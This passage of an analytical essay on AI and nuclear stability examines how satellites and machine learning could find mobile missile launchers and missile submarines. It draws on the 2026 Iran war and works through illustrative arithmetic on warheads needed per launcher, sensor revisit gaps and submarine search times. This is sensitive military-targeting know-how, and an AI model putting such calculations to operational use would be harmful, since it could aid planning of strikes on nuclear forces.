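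The most useful evidence would be warheads leaving storage for the units that fire them, especially if those units were hiding the movement and had no exercise scheduled. An observer would need years of records to know what is normal, and would want to check whether the troops went home when an exercise was due to end. Heavy losses, a short deadline and a leader preparing the public for nuclear war would all make the movement more alarming. Few governments can collect most of this evidence, and in 2022 even the United States relied on intercepts that it could not share.

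Such evidence could still leave the motive unclear, because a frightened state may also move its warheads secretly to protect them. Washington's approach in October 2022 made sense under either explanation. A private warning with an assurance could deter Russia if it was planning an attack, and was less likely than an American nuclear alert to frighten Moscow if it was not.

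## Using AI to find and target mobile missiles

The satellites and software that could show a rival taking warheads out of storage could also help an attacker find the rival's missiles. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) points out that frequent images of a country's nuclear forces make surprise less likely and arms treaties easier to check. The same images weaken any force that relies on hiding to survive.

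Missiles carried on trucks rely on being hard to find, unlike missiles in silos, which stay in one place and rely on concrete for protection. The truck, called a transporter-erector-launcher, carries the missile, raises it upright and fires it. To destroy one, an attacker has to notice it, tell it apart from other large vehicles, track it as it moves, and get a weapon to it before it leaves. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraqi mobile missiles even though it controlled the air over Iraq.

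### What AI adds at each step

Satellites now produce far more images than analysts could look at, but a neural network trained on labelled examples can pick out the few that may show a launcher. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find targets in drone video from Iraq and Syria. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a later American research programme trained algorithms to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary was about to launch a missile.

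Next, the attacker has to combine observations from different sources. A photograph, a radar echo and a burst of radio traffic may come from one vehicle or from three, and each has its own errors. Software compares times and positions to estimate which observations come from the same vehicle, and tries to find that vehicle again after a gap in coverage.

Predicting where a mobile launcher will go can shorten the search for it. A heavy launcher needs strong bridges, fuel, guards and firm ground to fire from, and its crew has habits. Some experts expect AI to learn the routines and doctrine behind a unit's movements, according to *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist. An attacker could then search the most likely places first.

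Finally, someone has to assign a weapon to the target. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American and Israeli forces used its help to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

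### How often satellites look

All of this depends on how often a sensor sees the launcher. Fetter and Sankaran give figures for several satellite systems as of 2024, and for a military radar network that the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007 but the United States never built.

| System | Sensor and finest detail | Coverage | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkySat, 21 satellites | Camera, 0.5 m | About 6 looks a day at a chosen spot | Daylight and clear sky |
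| SkySat, planned expansion | Camera, 0.3 m | Up to 30 looks a day | Daylight and clear sky |
| Dove, more than 150 satellites | Camera, 4 m | The whole Earth once a day | Too coarse to identify most vehicles |
| ICEYE, 18 satellites | Radar, up to 0.25 m | Works at night and through cloud | Small area on each orbit |
| Military design of 2007, 21 satellites | Radar, 1 m | A given area 20–40% of the time | $66–95 billion over 20 years |

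If cameras looked for a launcher six times a day at even intervals, it could travel 200 km at 50 km/h in the four hours between looks. With thirty looks a day, the gap would be 48 minutes and the launcher could travel 40 km. The gaps would often be longer, because cameras can see the ground for only about 30 per cent of hours over land on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather over two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four were visible at once for 64 hours that year, or 0.7 per cent of the time.

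The debate about finding mobile missiles is mostly about radar, because radar works at night and through cloud. One method builds up a detailed image of the ground as the satellite moves. Another detects the slight change in frequency that a moving vehicle causes in the echo. This is difficult from space because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger change, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected passenger vehicles moving as slowly as 8 km/h. This second method can show that something is moving and roughly how fast, but it can't distinguish a launcher from a lorry or track a vehicle that has stopped.

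New commercial radar satellites cost $5–10 million each, against about $1 billion for each extra satellite in the 2007 design, but Fetter and Sankaran also estimate that the small radars cover roughly a hundredth of the area. On those figures, the cost of watching a given area has fallen by half at most, before counting cheaper launches. The main gain is that hundreds of small satellites can return to a chosen road much more often than 21 large ones.

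In *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald (2021) simulated using constellations of radar satellites to find and track the launchers of a major power and a weaker one. Tracking required at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system.

### How well software recognises a launcher

Published tests of software against missile targets are rare. In one test reported in the press in 2021, the US Air Force had trained a recognition program on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The program worked well under those conditions. Testers then gave it data from a sensor tracking several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, though its output indicated a 90 per cent success rate.

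Image recognition has improved much since then, so the 25 per cent is a poor guide to what today's software can do. The gap between the two numbers is more worrying. Officers can discount a program they know is usually wrong, but this one gave no warning that it was working in conditions it had not been trained for. The same would be true of a search for a rival's launchers in wartime, because the rival would presumably save its best camouflage and decoys for a real war.

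Even very accurate software can produce a useless list of targets. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a program which mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 per cent of the time could still generate about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies a search of a whole country, with about a million ordinary vehicles for each launcher. If the attacker can narrow the search to an area with 10,000 vehicles for each launcher, the same program produces one false target for each real one. Knowing where to look may therefore matter more than having a better recognition program. Adding a second sensor, such as radar alongside a camera, also helps if the same objects don't fool both.

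### The arithmetic of a moving target

Suppose an attacker has found a real launcher and then loses sight of it. The following numbers are illustrative. The launcher drives at 50 km/h in an unknown direction, and a nuclear warhead destroys it anywhere within 3 km of the explosion. The time that matters is the whole delay between the last sighting and the warhead's arrival. After 10 minutes the launcher is somewhere within 8.3 km, an area of 218 sq km. After 30 minutes it is within 25 km, an area of 1,963 sq km. Dividing by the area that one warhead covers gives the number of warheads:

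N = (speed × delay / kill radius)²

Tripling the delay therefore multiplies the number of warheads by nine. The last column shows the number, rounded up, if the launcher must stay on one straight road, where each warhead covers 6 km.

| Delay | Farthest distance | Area | Warheads, by area alone | Warheads, one road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 218 sq km | 8 | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 16.7 km | 873 sq km | 31 | 6 |
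| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,963 sq km | 69 | 9 |
| 40 minutes | 33.3 km | 3,491 sq km | 123 | 12 |

The area figures are slightly low, because circles leave gaps unless they overlap, and closing the gaps takes about a fifth more warheads. But they are too high for most terrain, since no launcher can drive at 50 km/h through forest or across a river. The number needed for a real road network falls somewhere between the last two columns. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that several to a dozen warheads are needed for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or drive off them.

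Long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, so the lower three rows of the table still apply to an attacker that watches the launcher until the moment of firing. Software can shorten the time between a photograph and a launch order, but not the flight. Sending new coordinates to a missile in flight would help, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them because it fears that an enemy could interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Ballistic warheads also cannot change course once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. Weapons based closer to the target would arrive sooner, which is partly why the Pershing II missiles alarmed Moscow in 1983.

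If the defender deploys nine decoys for each launcher and the attacker cannot tell them apart, the attacker has to deal with ten times as many targets. Clouds add to the attacker's delay when it relies on cameras. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example* argues that scholars have underrated the importance of regular gaps in coverage lasting tens of minutes, because each gap gives the launcher another chance to escape. A tunnel hides a launcher while it is inside, but an attacker that knows where the entrances are can bomb them shut.

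### The hunt for launchers in Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest recent test of these methods. Iran's launchers carried conventional missiles, and the United States and Israel attacked them with conventional weapons. A conventional bomb has to hit the launcher or land very close to it, so the attackers could not bombard a whole area. They needed to see the launcher at the moment of attack.

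They had unusually good conditions for this. An analyst quoted in Hvylya's *Israel Claims 300 Missile Launchers Destroyed* credits the results to prewar intelligence on storage bases and dispersal routes, and to what he presumes were large numbers of drones circling over Iran "with near impunity". A drone overhead cuts the delay in the table almost to zero.

By 11 March the Israeli military believed that Iran had about 160 working launchers out of an estimated 500, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026). It had destroyed about a third and damaged another third too badly to use. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the total then barely changed during a week of intensive strikes.

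The United States and Israel shared much of the same information but disagreed about how many of Iran's missile launchers were left. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group in New York, reported that in early April, nearly five weeks into the war, American intelligence judged roughly half of the launchers to be intact, while Israeli officials thought only 20 to 25 per cent were operational. The two apparently used different criteria. A launcher behind a collapsed tunnel entrance, for example, could be intact but unusable. Sources cited by KQ2, an American television station, said that Iranian crews were managing to fire and then move, which made them hard to track.

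Iran also seems to have tried to hide some launchers before the war by moving them out of its underground "missile cities", most of whose locations the United States and Israel knew, according to To Vima's *Iran's Underground Missile Cities Have Become One of Its Biggest Vulnerabilities*. The same article reports an American claim that Iranian missile launches fell by 86 per cent in four days. The hunt may have suppressed many launchers without destroying them, because crews that expect a drone overhead have good reason to stay under cover. By November, American intelligence estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its pre-war stock, according to Ynet's *הערכת המודיעין שסותרת את ההצהרות על "השמדה"* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. An Israeli source told Ynet that Iran was rearming, so some of these missiles may be new.

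It is hard to separate AI's contribution from that of drones, spies and control of the air. The Iranian figures mostly suggest that the side hiding its missiles would have the advantage in a nuclear first strike. The attackers had weeks, flew almost unopposed and still left somewhere between a fifth and a half of the launchers. An attacker facing nuclear missiles would want to destroy nearly all of them in the first hour, before any could fire. Russia and China would also shoot at drones over their territory. North Korea and Pakistan have weaker air defences, so the war probably gives them less reassurance.

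### Whether hidden forces are losing their safety

The best-known argument that mobile missiles are becoming easier to find comes from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argue that states have protected nuclear weapons mainly by hardening and hiding them, but that more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective and better sensors are now doing the same to hiding. According to an ISSF review of their article, they think this generation of sensors is different because Cold War satellites took occasional pictures, while current systems watch persistently, collect many types of signal and send the data back in real time. Each improvement may be modest, but a launcher has to evade all of the sensors together.

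Lieber and Press conclude that a state must keep working to have a secure second-strike force. They argue that this also helps explain why nuclear powers have kept competing when, in theory, each side's ability to retaliate should have made competition pointless. They advise the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, shares their concern about sensors. Lin's review quotes her warning that ubiquitous sensing and data analysis may let adversaries reliably detect secure retaliatory forces, even moving ones.

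Geist disagrees about where the technology leads. In *Military Deception*, Geist and his RAND colleague Blumenthal (2019) argue that AI may help hiders more than finders because the hider has better data. A state can photograph its own launchers from every angle, record their radio traffic and scan them with its own radar. It can then train software to generate false signatures that resemble the real ones. The finder has only what it can collect from a distance, and the hider may have planted some of that. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated system for planning such deceptions a "fog of war machine". According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, the machines described in the book combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and tricks against radar.

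A state can hide a mobile missile launcher without building convincing fakes. It can mix decoys, false transmissions and oddly arranged real equipment until neither software nor analysts can make sense of the scene. It can also make the launcher look ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle outwardly identical to a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that, even in the sharpest satellite images, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. They add that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

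Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make recognition software based on neural networks name the wrong object. The same changes often work on other networks, so an attacker can develop them on a substitute without seeing the original. In 2020 one team defeated 13 proposed defences against such changes. Most of this work used digital images. Researchers have also fooled networks with altered road signs, but fooling a radar satellite with a painted truck is harder. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) describe Chinese troops learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's systems.

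Geist also doubts that more sensors would be enough to locate the missiles, because many different arrangements of vehicles could have produced the same observations. More data rules some of them out, but in the worst cases the computing needed to find the right one grows faster than any realistic supply of computers. Lin finds this persuasive but notes that real battlefields may be easier than the worst case, and that a good approximate answer can take far less computing than a perfect one. A large nuclear warhead only needs to land within a few kilometres of its target, so an approximate answer may be good enough unless the side hiding the missiles has arranged its decoys to exploit the shortcuts used in the approximation.

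Lieber and Press's claims about sensors are well supported, and a state that still hid its launchers as it did in 1990 would leave them vulnerable. But as Lin points out, it is implausible that a nuclear state would watch its deterrent become vulnerable and do nothing. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, dropped strips of metal foil and jammed the radar. The political scientist Paul Bracken describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together, in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). The public evidence favours Geist's argument on Russia and China. Lieber and Press could well be right about small forces, or governments too poor or too complacent to practise deception.

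A state hiding its launchers also needs much less success than the attacker. If it has 20 launchers and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 20 is about 12 per cent (0.9^20), and on average two survive. At 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82 per cent. These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others, which is doubtful when the attacker uses the same software to find them all. An unnoticed flaw in the recognition program could cause it to miss every launcher, and a stolen dispersal plan could expose them all. An attack might therefore succeed almost completely or fail completely, and the attacker would not know which to expect.

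Better evidence would come from a state hunting its own launchers, though it would have good reason to keep the results secret. It would send them out for several weeks with every decoy, jammer and false signal it has, while a separate team tried to follow them using the satellites and software a rival is likely to own. The exercise would measure how long the team tracked each launcher, how many false targets it accepted, and how far each launcher had moved by the time a weapon could have arrived. If the team tracked most launchers continuously for days despite the countermeasures, Lieber and Press would be right about that force. If it lost them for half an hour at a time, an attacker would probably run out of warheads, based on the figures in the table. At 69 warheads per launcher, attacking 50 launchers would take 3,450, close to the whole American stockpile of about 3,700.

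### A capability that nobody can count

Secrecy makes tracking software a poor way to signal. A bomber on a runway can deter because the rival can see it. Rivals can also count and compare ships, aircraft and missiles, but the value of a military AI system depends on how it performs against an enemy trying to defeat it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that even accurate benchmarks would not reveal this performance, and that no state will show its real capabilities.

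Suppose country A has software that can track country B's mobile missile launchers. Announcing it might make B more cautious, but A would probably have to prove the claim, for instance by publishing the positions of launchers that B thought were hidden. B would then know which launchers had been found and could work out how. It might change its radio procedures, repaint its vehicles or buy decoys, and within months A could lose a capability it had spent years building. If A keeps the software secret, it preserves the advantage for a war, but the software cannot deter B because B does not know it exists. *On the Radar*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, assesses surveillance systems partly by how much military advantage each gets from secrecy and how much its owner would lose if the secret came out.

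In practice B usually has some information. It reads about Project Maven and sees A launch satellites, so it suspects that A has software for finding mobile missiles but doesn't know how good it is. A cannot easily reassure B, because B cannot verify that A lacks the means for a first strike. A could invite inspectors to examine a program, but they could not rule out a better one on another computer or an update the following week.

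B is therefore likely to plan for a version that works. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, first in bombers (the "bomber gap") and then in missiles (the "missile gap"). A similar error about software could last much longer, because satellites could eventually count bombers and missiles but can't show how well software works.

The worst case has limits, because to destroy launchers A needs not only software but also sensors and weapons, many of which B can count. If A has too few radar satellites to look for launchers more than a few times a day, or too few warheads to cover the roads, even excellent software will not give it a disarming strike. Limits on satellites or warheads could therefore reassure B even if nobody inspects A's algorithms. Such limits work less well for conventional weapons, which are numerous and have many other uses.

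Fear of tracking also makes B want to move its launchers earlier. Launchers in their garrisons are easy targets because the garrisons' locations are known. If B thinks A's sensors will soon be concentrated on its roads, it will want the launchers under cover before then, perhaps in the first hours of a crisis. Diplomacy will have hardly started, and a column of launchers leaving the gate can look like preparation for an attack. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this can be dangerous even if A doesn't track launchers continuously. If A can see them preparing to leave, it may conclude that it has a last, brief chance to destroy them. This is the dangerous interval in the threshold model, before the launchers reach cover.

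Some states avoid part of this problem by moving launchers all the time. Russia's Yars launchers go on patrol so regularly that their departure reveals little about Moscow's intentions, but each patrol gives the rival's software more examples to learn from. A dispersal by India or Pakistan would stand out because their forces are normally off alert. A state that does not trust its hiding places may also build more missiles or prepare to launch on warning. The deception Geist describes would not fully solve the problem either. He and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world", in which each side knows that the other is hiding something and suspects that even honest attempts at openness are staged.

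### Conventional strikes that hit nuclear forces

An AI system built for conventional war could endanger nuclear weapons even if nobody intends it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) attributes this to "entanglement", meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share launchers, bases, satellites and command posts. Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles with either type of warhead. China's regional missile force also mixes the two, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that American attacks on it during a war over Taiwan could look to Beijing like the start of a disarming first strike.

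AI could make this mistake easier to make. A commander might ask software to find enemy missile launchers because they are firing at friendly airfields. The software would identify vehicles by their shape and movement, which don't show what kind of warhead they carry, and add them to a list of hundreds of targets. Officers settle many targets before a war begins, but moving launchers appear at short notice. At the pace of the first day in Iran, one person checking every target around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each, though in practice many officers share the work. Officers could keep known nuclear units off the list, unless the enemy has hidden which units are nuclear.

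The rival would see its nuclear launchers disappearing one by one but could not see the target list, so it might reasonably think the losses were deliberate. SIPRI adds that AI can change how states act merely by appearing effective. A state that believes AI has made its conventional weapons better at destroying nuclear forces may be bolder in using them, and a rival that believes the same may feel pressed to use its own weapons before it loses them.

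Ukraine has already attacked Russian nuclear forces with conventional weapons. SIPRI notes that Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against bases for Russia's strategic bombers and against an early-warning radar. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones close to their targets inside tractor-trailers and blew up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft (Singer 2025, *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*). Geist and Blumenthal had allowed that deception could help the attacker, as it did here. Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack the bombers, because Russia was using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

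Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, even though its 2024 doctrine mentions drones. Its restraint is modestly reassuring. But Russia had hundreds of missiles on land and at sea, so losing a dozen aircraft did not threaten its ability to retaliate, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure for the near future and is more concerned about smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. A country with a few dozen launchers that lost ten of them to conventional strikes in a day would have much more reason to think it was losing its deterrent.

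## Missile submarines: hidden forces as signals, and whether AI could find them

A missile submarine on patrol is already hidden when a crisis begins, so its crew can stay hidden and able to retaliate without doing anything a rival could mistake for preparing to attack. A truck-mounted missile becomes hard to find only after it leaves its garrison, and its departure can look like the start of an attack. In the threshold model, the submarine raises L1, the rival's loss from striking first, without raising p, the rival's fear of attack.

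Hiding also makes submarines a poor way to send messages. A government that wants to show resolve in a particular week can line up bombers on a runway, but it can't show a rival a submarine without revealing the submarine's location.

### Making a hidden force visible

Some governments give up a missile submarine's concealment for a few days to send a signal. In October 2022 an American general boarded the *West Virginia* on the surface of the Arabian Sea, and his command publicised the visit. In July 2023 the *Kentucky* docked at Busan to reassure South Korea, the first American missile submarine to visit the country in about 40 years. North Korea fired two short-range missiles the next day, and its defence minister said the visit might meet his country's legal conditions for using nuclear weapons. The *Kentucky* was easy to find while it was in port, but the United States had other missile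 submarines at sea. France was more discreet in March 2022, when it sent out extra submarines without announcing it and left Russian intelligence to notice.

A leader can also just say that submarines have moved, as President Trump did in August 2025. After he shortened a deadline for Russia to begin ceasefire talks with Ukraine, Dmitry Medvedev responded on 31 July by telling him to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, DW reported. The Dead Hand is a semi-automatic Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership was dead. The next day Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions", according to bne IntelliNews' *Trump orders nuclear submarine deployment amid escalating dispute with Russia's Medvedev*. He did not say where they were, or whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered, as Dawn's *Russia urges caution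 in nuclear ‘rhetoric’ after Trump comments* (2025) pointed out. When a reporter later asked about them, he said they were "where they have to be", according to Espreso's *Trump confirms deployment of U.S. nuclear submarines after Medvedev’s threats* (2025).

The threat to Russia depended on the type of submarine. A missile submarine can hit targets thousands of miles away, so moving two closer to Russia would have added little to the threat. Attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, could have endangered Russia's missile submarines if they had gone to the Arctic. The public could not tell which kind Trump meant, or whether any submarine had changed course.

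Moscow treated the announcement as talk. On 4 August the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said American submarines were always on alert anyway and asked everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric (Shelton, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*, 2025). He also distanced the Kremlin from Medvedev by saying that Putin decides foreign policy (Ukrainska Pravda, *Kremlin spokesman says Russia is "very cautious" about nuclear weapons statements*, 2025). Medvedev had posted nothing more by then, but three days of silence is weak evidence that the announcement had restrained him. Trump could have made the same statement without moving any submarines, so Moscow had little reason to infer much from it.

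### How navies find submarines

In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick (2025), who has worked on undersea warfare research since 1985, cites the accident in *Undersea nuclear forces* as evidence of how hard modern submarines are to detect, even from another submarine. He also gives ranges for the main detection methods. His figures for listening come from a Chinese naval study of American equipment in the Miyako Strait, between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

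| Method | Range | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listening with an array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km for a slow submarine, 3–49 km for a fast one | Slow submarines make little noise |
| Listening with a long array on the seabed | 5–63 km for a slow submarine, 50–90 km for a fast one | Cannot move |
| Sending out pulses of sound (active sonar), Yellow Sea | 3.5–5 km, sometimes more | Reveals the searcher from much farther away |
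| Measuring magnetic disturbance | About 1 km, with claims of 6 km for quantum sensors | The disturbance fades quickly with distance |
| Measuring electric fields | Tens of metres | Natural noise hides the signal |
| Looking for wakes by radar from space | No reliable range for a slow, deep submarine | Depth, low speed and wind |

Missile submarines on patrol usually travel slowly. A line of seabed arrays across the 250 km wide Miyako Strait would need between 2 and 25 arrays to detect a slow submarine, depending on conditions. Noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps many of its missile submarines, shipping has been adding about 10 decibels of noise a decade, a tenfold increase in power. Warming water also changes how sound travels, and simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest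 that it will shorten detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

The magnetic disturbance from a submarine weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be 216 times as sensitive to detect it at 6 km rather than 1 km. Decoys could also fool such a sensitive instrument more easily.

Satellites would avoid some of these limits if they could detect a submarine's effects at the surface. A moving submarine creates turbulence and mixes water of different temperatures, and some of this disturbance can reach the surface, where radar may detect it. This works best when the submarine is fast and shallow. Lasers can penetrate a short way into the water, but clouds block them, and clouds cover 50 to 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait on average. Stefanick found no demonstrated space sensor that could track slow, deep submarines across an ocean.

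### What machine learning can add

Software that monitors underwater sound for submarines has to classify each faint pattern as a submarine or just the sea, perhaps millions of times an hour over a large area. As with missile warning, making the software more sensitive catches quieter submarines but produces more false alarms.

Suppose the software makes a million decisions an hour and raises a false alarm once in 100,000, or ten times an hour. If the crew needs an hour to check each alarm, every hour of searching adds ten hours of checking, and the search takes 11 times as long. If better software cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, each hour of searching would add only six minutes of checking. Machine learning could plausibly help a lot, because neural networks are good at telling similar sounds apart when they have enough examples.

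AI can't recover a sound that has faded completely into the noise. Stefanick reports that published systems still do worse as the signal weakens, and that the most successful ones combine neural networks with models of ocean physics. A navy is also unlikely to have many recordings of a rival's newest submarine at its quietest. Stefanick's review predates much of the recent progress in AI, but Sanchez (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* after examining quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection, and he called the gains evolutionary.

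The side protecting submarines can use the same software, often with better data, because its fixed sensors record the same waters for years and it knows where its own ships were. It can also play recordings of a real submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia's Surrogat, an underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 km, can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail.

### The arithmetic of a search

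Russia and China keep most of their missile submarines in "bastions", defended seas near home. Stefanick estimates that these cover about 3 million sq km for each country. He imagines an American search for five submarines in one of them, using assumptions that favour the searchers. The United States sends ten attack submarines and knows which 600,000 sq km area each target is patrolling. Its crews detect anything within 10 km, never have a false alarm and meet no opposition.

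An attack submarine moving at 10 km/h sweeps a path 20 km wide, or 200 sq km an hour. Two of them need about 63 days to cover one patrol area. But the target is moving too, and may wander into water they have already searched. The chance that they have found it after t days is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−t/63)

| Days of searching | Chance of having found a particular submarine | Chance of having found all five |
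| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | 39% | 1% |
| 63 | 63% | 10% |
| 126 | 86% | 48% |
| 189 | 95% | 77% |

Software that doubled the detection range would halve all these times, so a search with a 77 per cent chance of finding all five would take about three months. A tenfold increase, to 100 km, would cut that search to 19 days. That would be a serious threat, but 100 km is longer than any detection range in the Chinese study, including those for fast submarines.

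American missile submarines have roughly ten times as much ocean to hide in, so on the same assumptions the 189-day search would take more than five years.

### From detection to continuous tracking

In the table, a submarine counts as found even if the searchers lose it an hour later. But an attacker planning a disarming strike needs to know the location of every submarine at the same time.

Suppose five pairs of attack submarines each hunt a different target. Each pair takes 63 days on average to find its target, then follows it for 30 days before losing it and starting again, so it tracks the target about 32 per cent of the time. If the five hunts are independent, all five targets are tracked at once on roughly one day in 300. To track all five at once half the time, the hunters would need to follow each one for well over a year without a break, which is much longer than a patrol.

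A navy that follows missile submarines from port does not have to search for them, and the United States did this successfully in the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". His account is the best evidence that a navy can continuously track a rival's missile submarines. But American attack submarines were then far quieter than their targets, and there were 96 of them in the two oceans in 1985, compared with 50 in 2022. Passive sonar shows the direction of a sound but not its distance, so a pursuer has to manoeuvre to locate the target, and must be able to go faster than the target without being heard. Stefanick doubts that the United States will regain its old advantage over Russia and China.

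The pursuer is also at risk. A missile submarine can lead it past friendly sensors on the seabed, a trick the CIA called "delousing". The sensors can also find the pursuer while it is still searching. If they take 30 days on average to find an intruder, and the intruder takes 63 days on average to find its target, the intruder is found first about 68 per cent of the time (63/(63 + 30)).

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of underwater drones to stalk missile submarines, though sending data through deep water remains difficult. Energy also limits how long each drone can follow a submarine. Stefanick cites a Chinese design study in which a large underwater drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, enough for about 12 days. Following a submarine for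 months would therefore take a relay of drones, and nobody would know in advance where each would need to hand over to the next. If drones can signal to one another over 10 km, covering 10 million sq km takes about 100,000 of them, not counting those in transit or repair. Waiting outside a port would take far fewer drones, but the defender would know to look for them there.

### The "transparent oceans" forecast

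Analysts have predicted since at least 2015 that submarines will lose their cover. That year, Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* described a study in which Bryan Clark, a former submariner, argued that new sensors and big-data computing were making submarines much easier to detect. According to Asia Times, David Stupples, an engineer at City St George's, University of London, expects that in the mid-2030s submarines will become unable to move unseen, because AI will combine data from many sensors and learn to predict where they will go. Chris McGuire, a former American official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that planners cannot count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years, because AI will need much less signal to detect them. In the same conversation, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, said he did not think the oceans would become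 transparent soon, though he later allowed that the problem could arrive in the coming years.

Combining sensors helps when each has detected something. A faint sound and a slight magnetic disturbance in the same place are better evidence together than either alone. But a slow, deep submarine may leave no wake for a radar satellite to detect, and the satellite then adds little, however good the software. The forecasters' case is stronger for submarines that are noisy, shallow or near a hostile coast. Cote (2019) argues in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans* that whether submarines can be found depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

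China plans a five-layer surveillance network across several seas and oceans, according to Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. Stefanick expects rivals to see any ocean-wide system being built and to prepare jamming and decoys before it is ready. Tracking software is different because a state can improve it in secret, which could get more out of sensors already in place.

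For the next decade or two, the public evidence favours Stefanick and Sanchez. The 2050s are much less certain, and submarines now under construction will still be in service then. *Transparent Oceans*, an Australian National University study, looked that far ahead and raised the possibility that submarines might become impossible to hide. AI may also speed up research that could produce a new kind of sensor. Stefanick himself wants the United States to keep studying ocean physics in case it has missed a workable combination.

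### Countries with one submarine at sea

Much of this reassurance comes from having several submarines at sea. Britain usually keeps one of its four missile submarines on patrol and has no other nuclear weapons of its own. An attacker would have to find only that one, since those in port are easy targets. On the assumptions in the table, the attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of finding it after 63 days, compared with 10 per cent for finding all five. In the tracking example, the attacker would know the submarine's location about a third of the time.

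Britain's real position is better than this, because its submarines can use the open Atlantic and Russian forces hunting them would be far from home. But a single lucky detection could matter enormously, and so could an accident. Each of the submarines in the 2009 collision may have been its country's only one on patrol. A country with one submarine on patrol can make itself safer by sending out a second, as France did in 2022, but an adversary could see the empty berth in satellite images.

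### Acting on a capability that may not exist

Governments have to decide now what to build for the 2050s, so even wrong forecasts can change their behaviour. Vaddi thinks even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. McGuire would still build the new Columbia-class submarines, but would plan for the possibility that they won't be safe.

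A government that has lost confidence in its submarines might hurry them out of port at the first sign of trouble, which would create the same problem as with mobile launchers. It might instead hold them in guarded waters and treat any foreign attack submarine there as the start of a first strike. That would be dangerous in a conventional war, when attack submarines might enter the same waters to hunt ordinary warships. Stefanick cites advice from the China specialist David Logan that the United States might have to limit its hunting of Chinese missile submarines, even at some military disadvantage, to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation.

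Overconfidence on the hunting side could be worse. A government that wrongly believes it can track every submarine will underestimate L1 and may strike on a weaker suspicion, then suffer the retaliation it thought it had prevented. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles, possibly with official approval, have claimed that a detection network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent, a claim outsiders cannot test.

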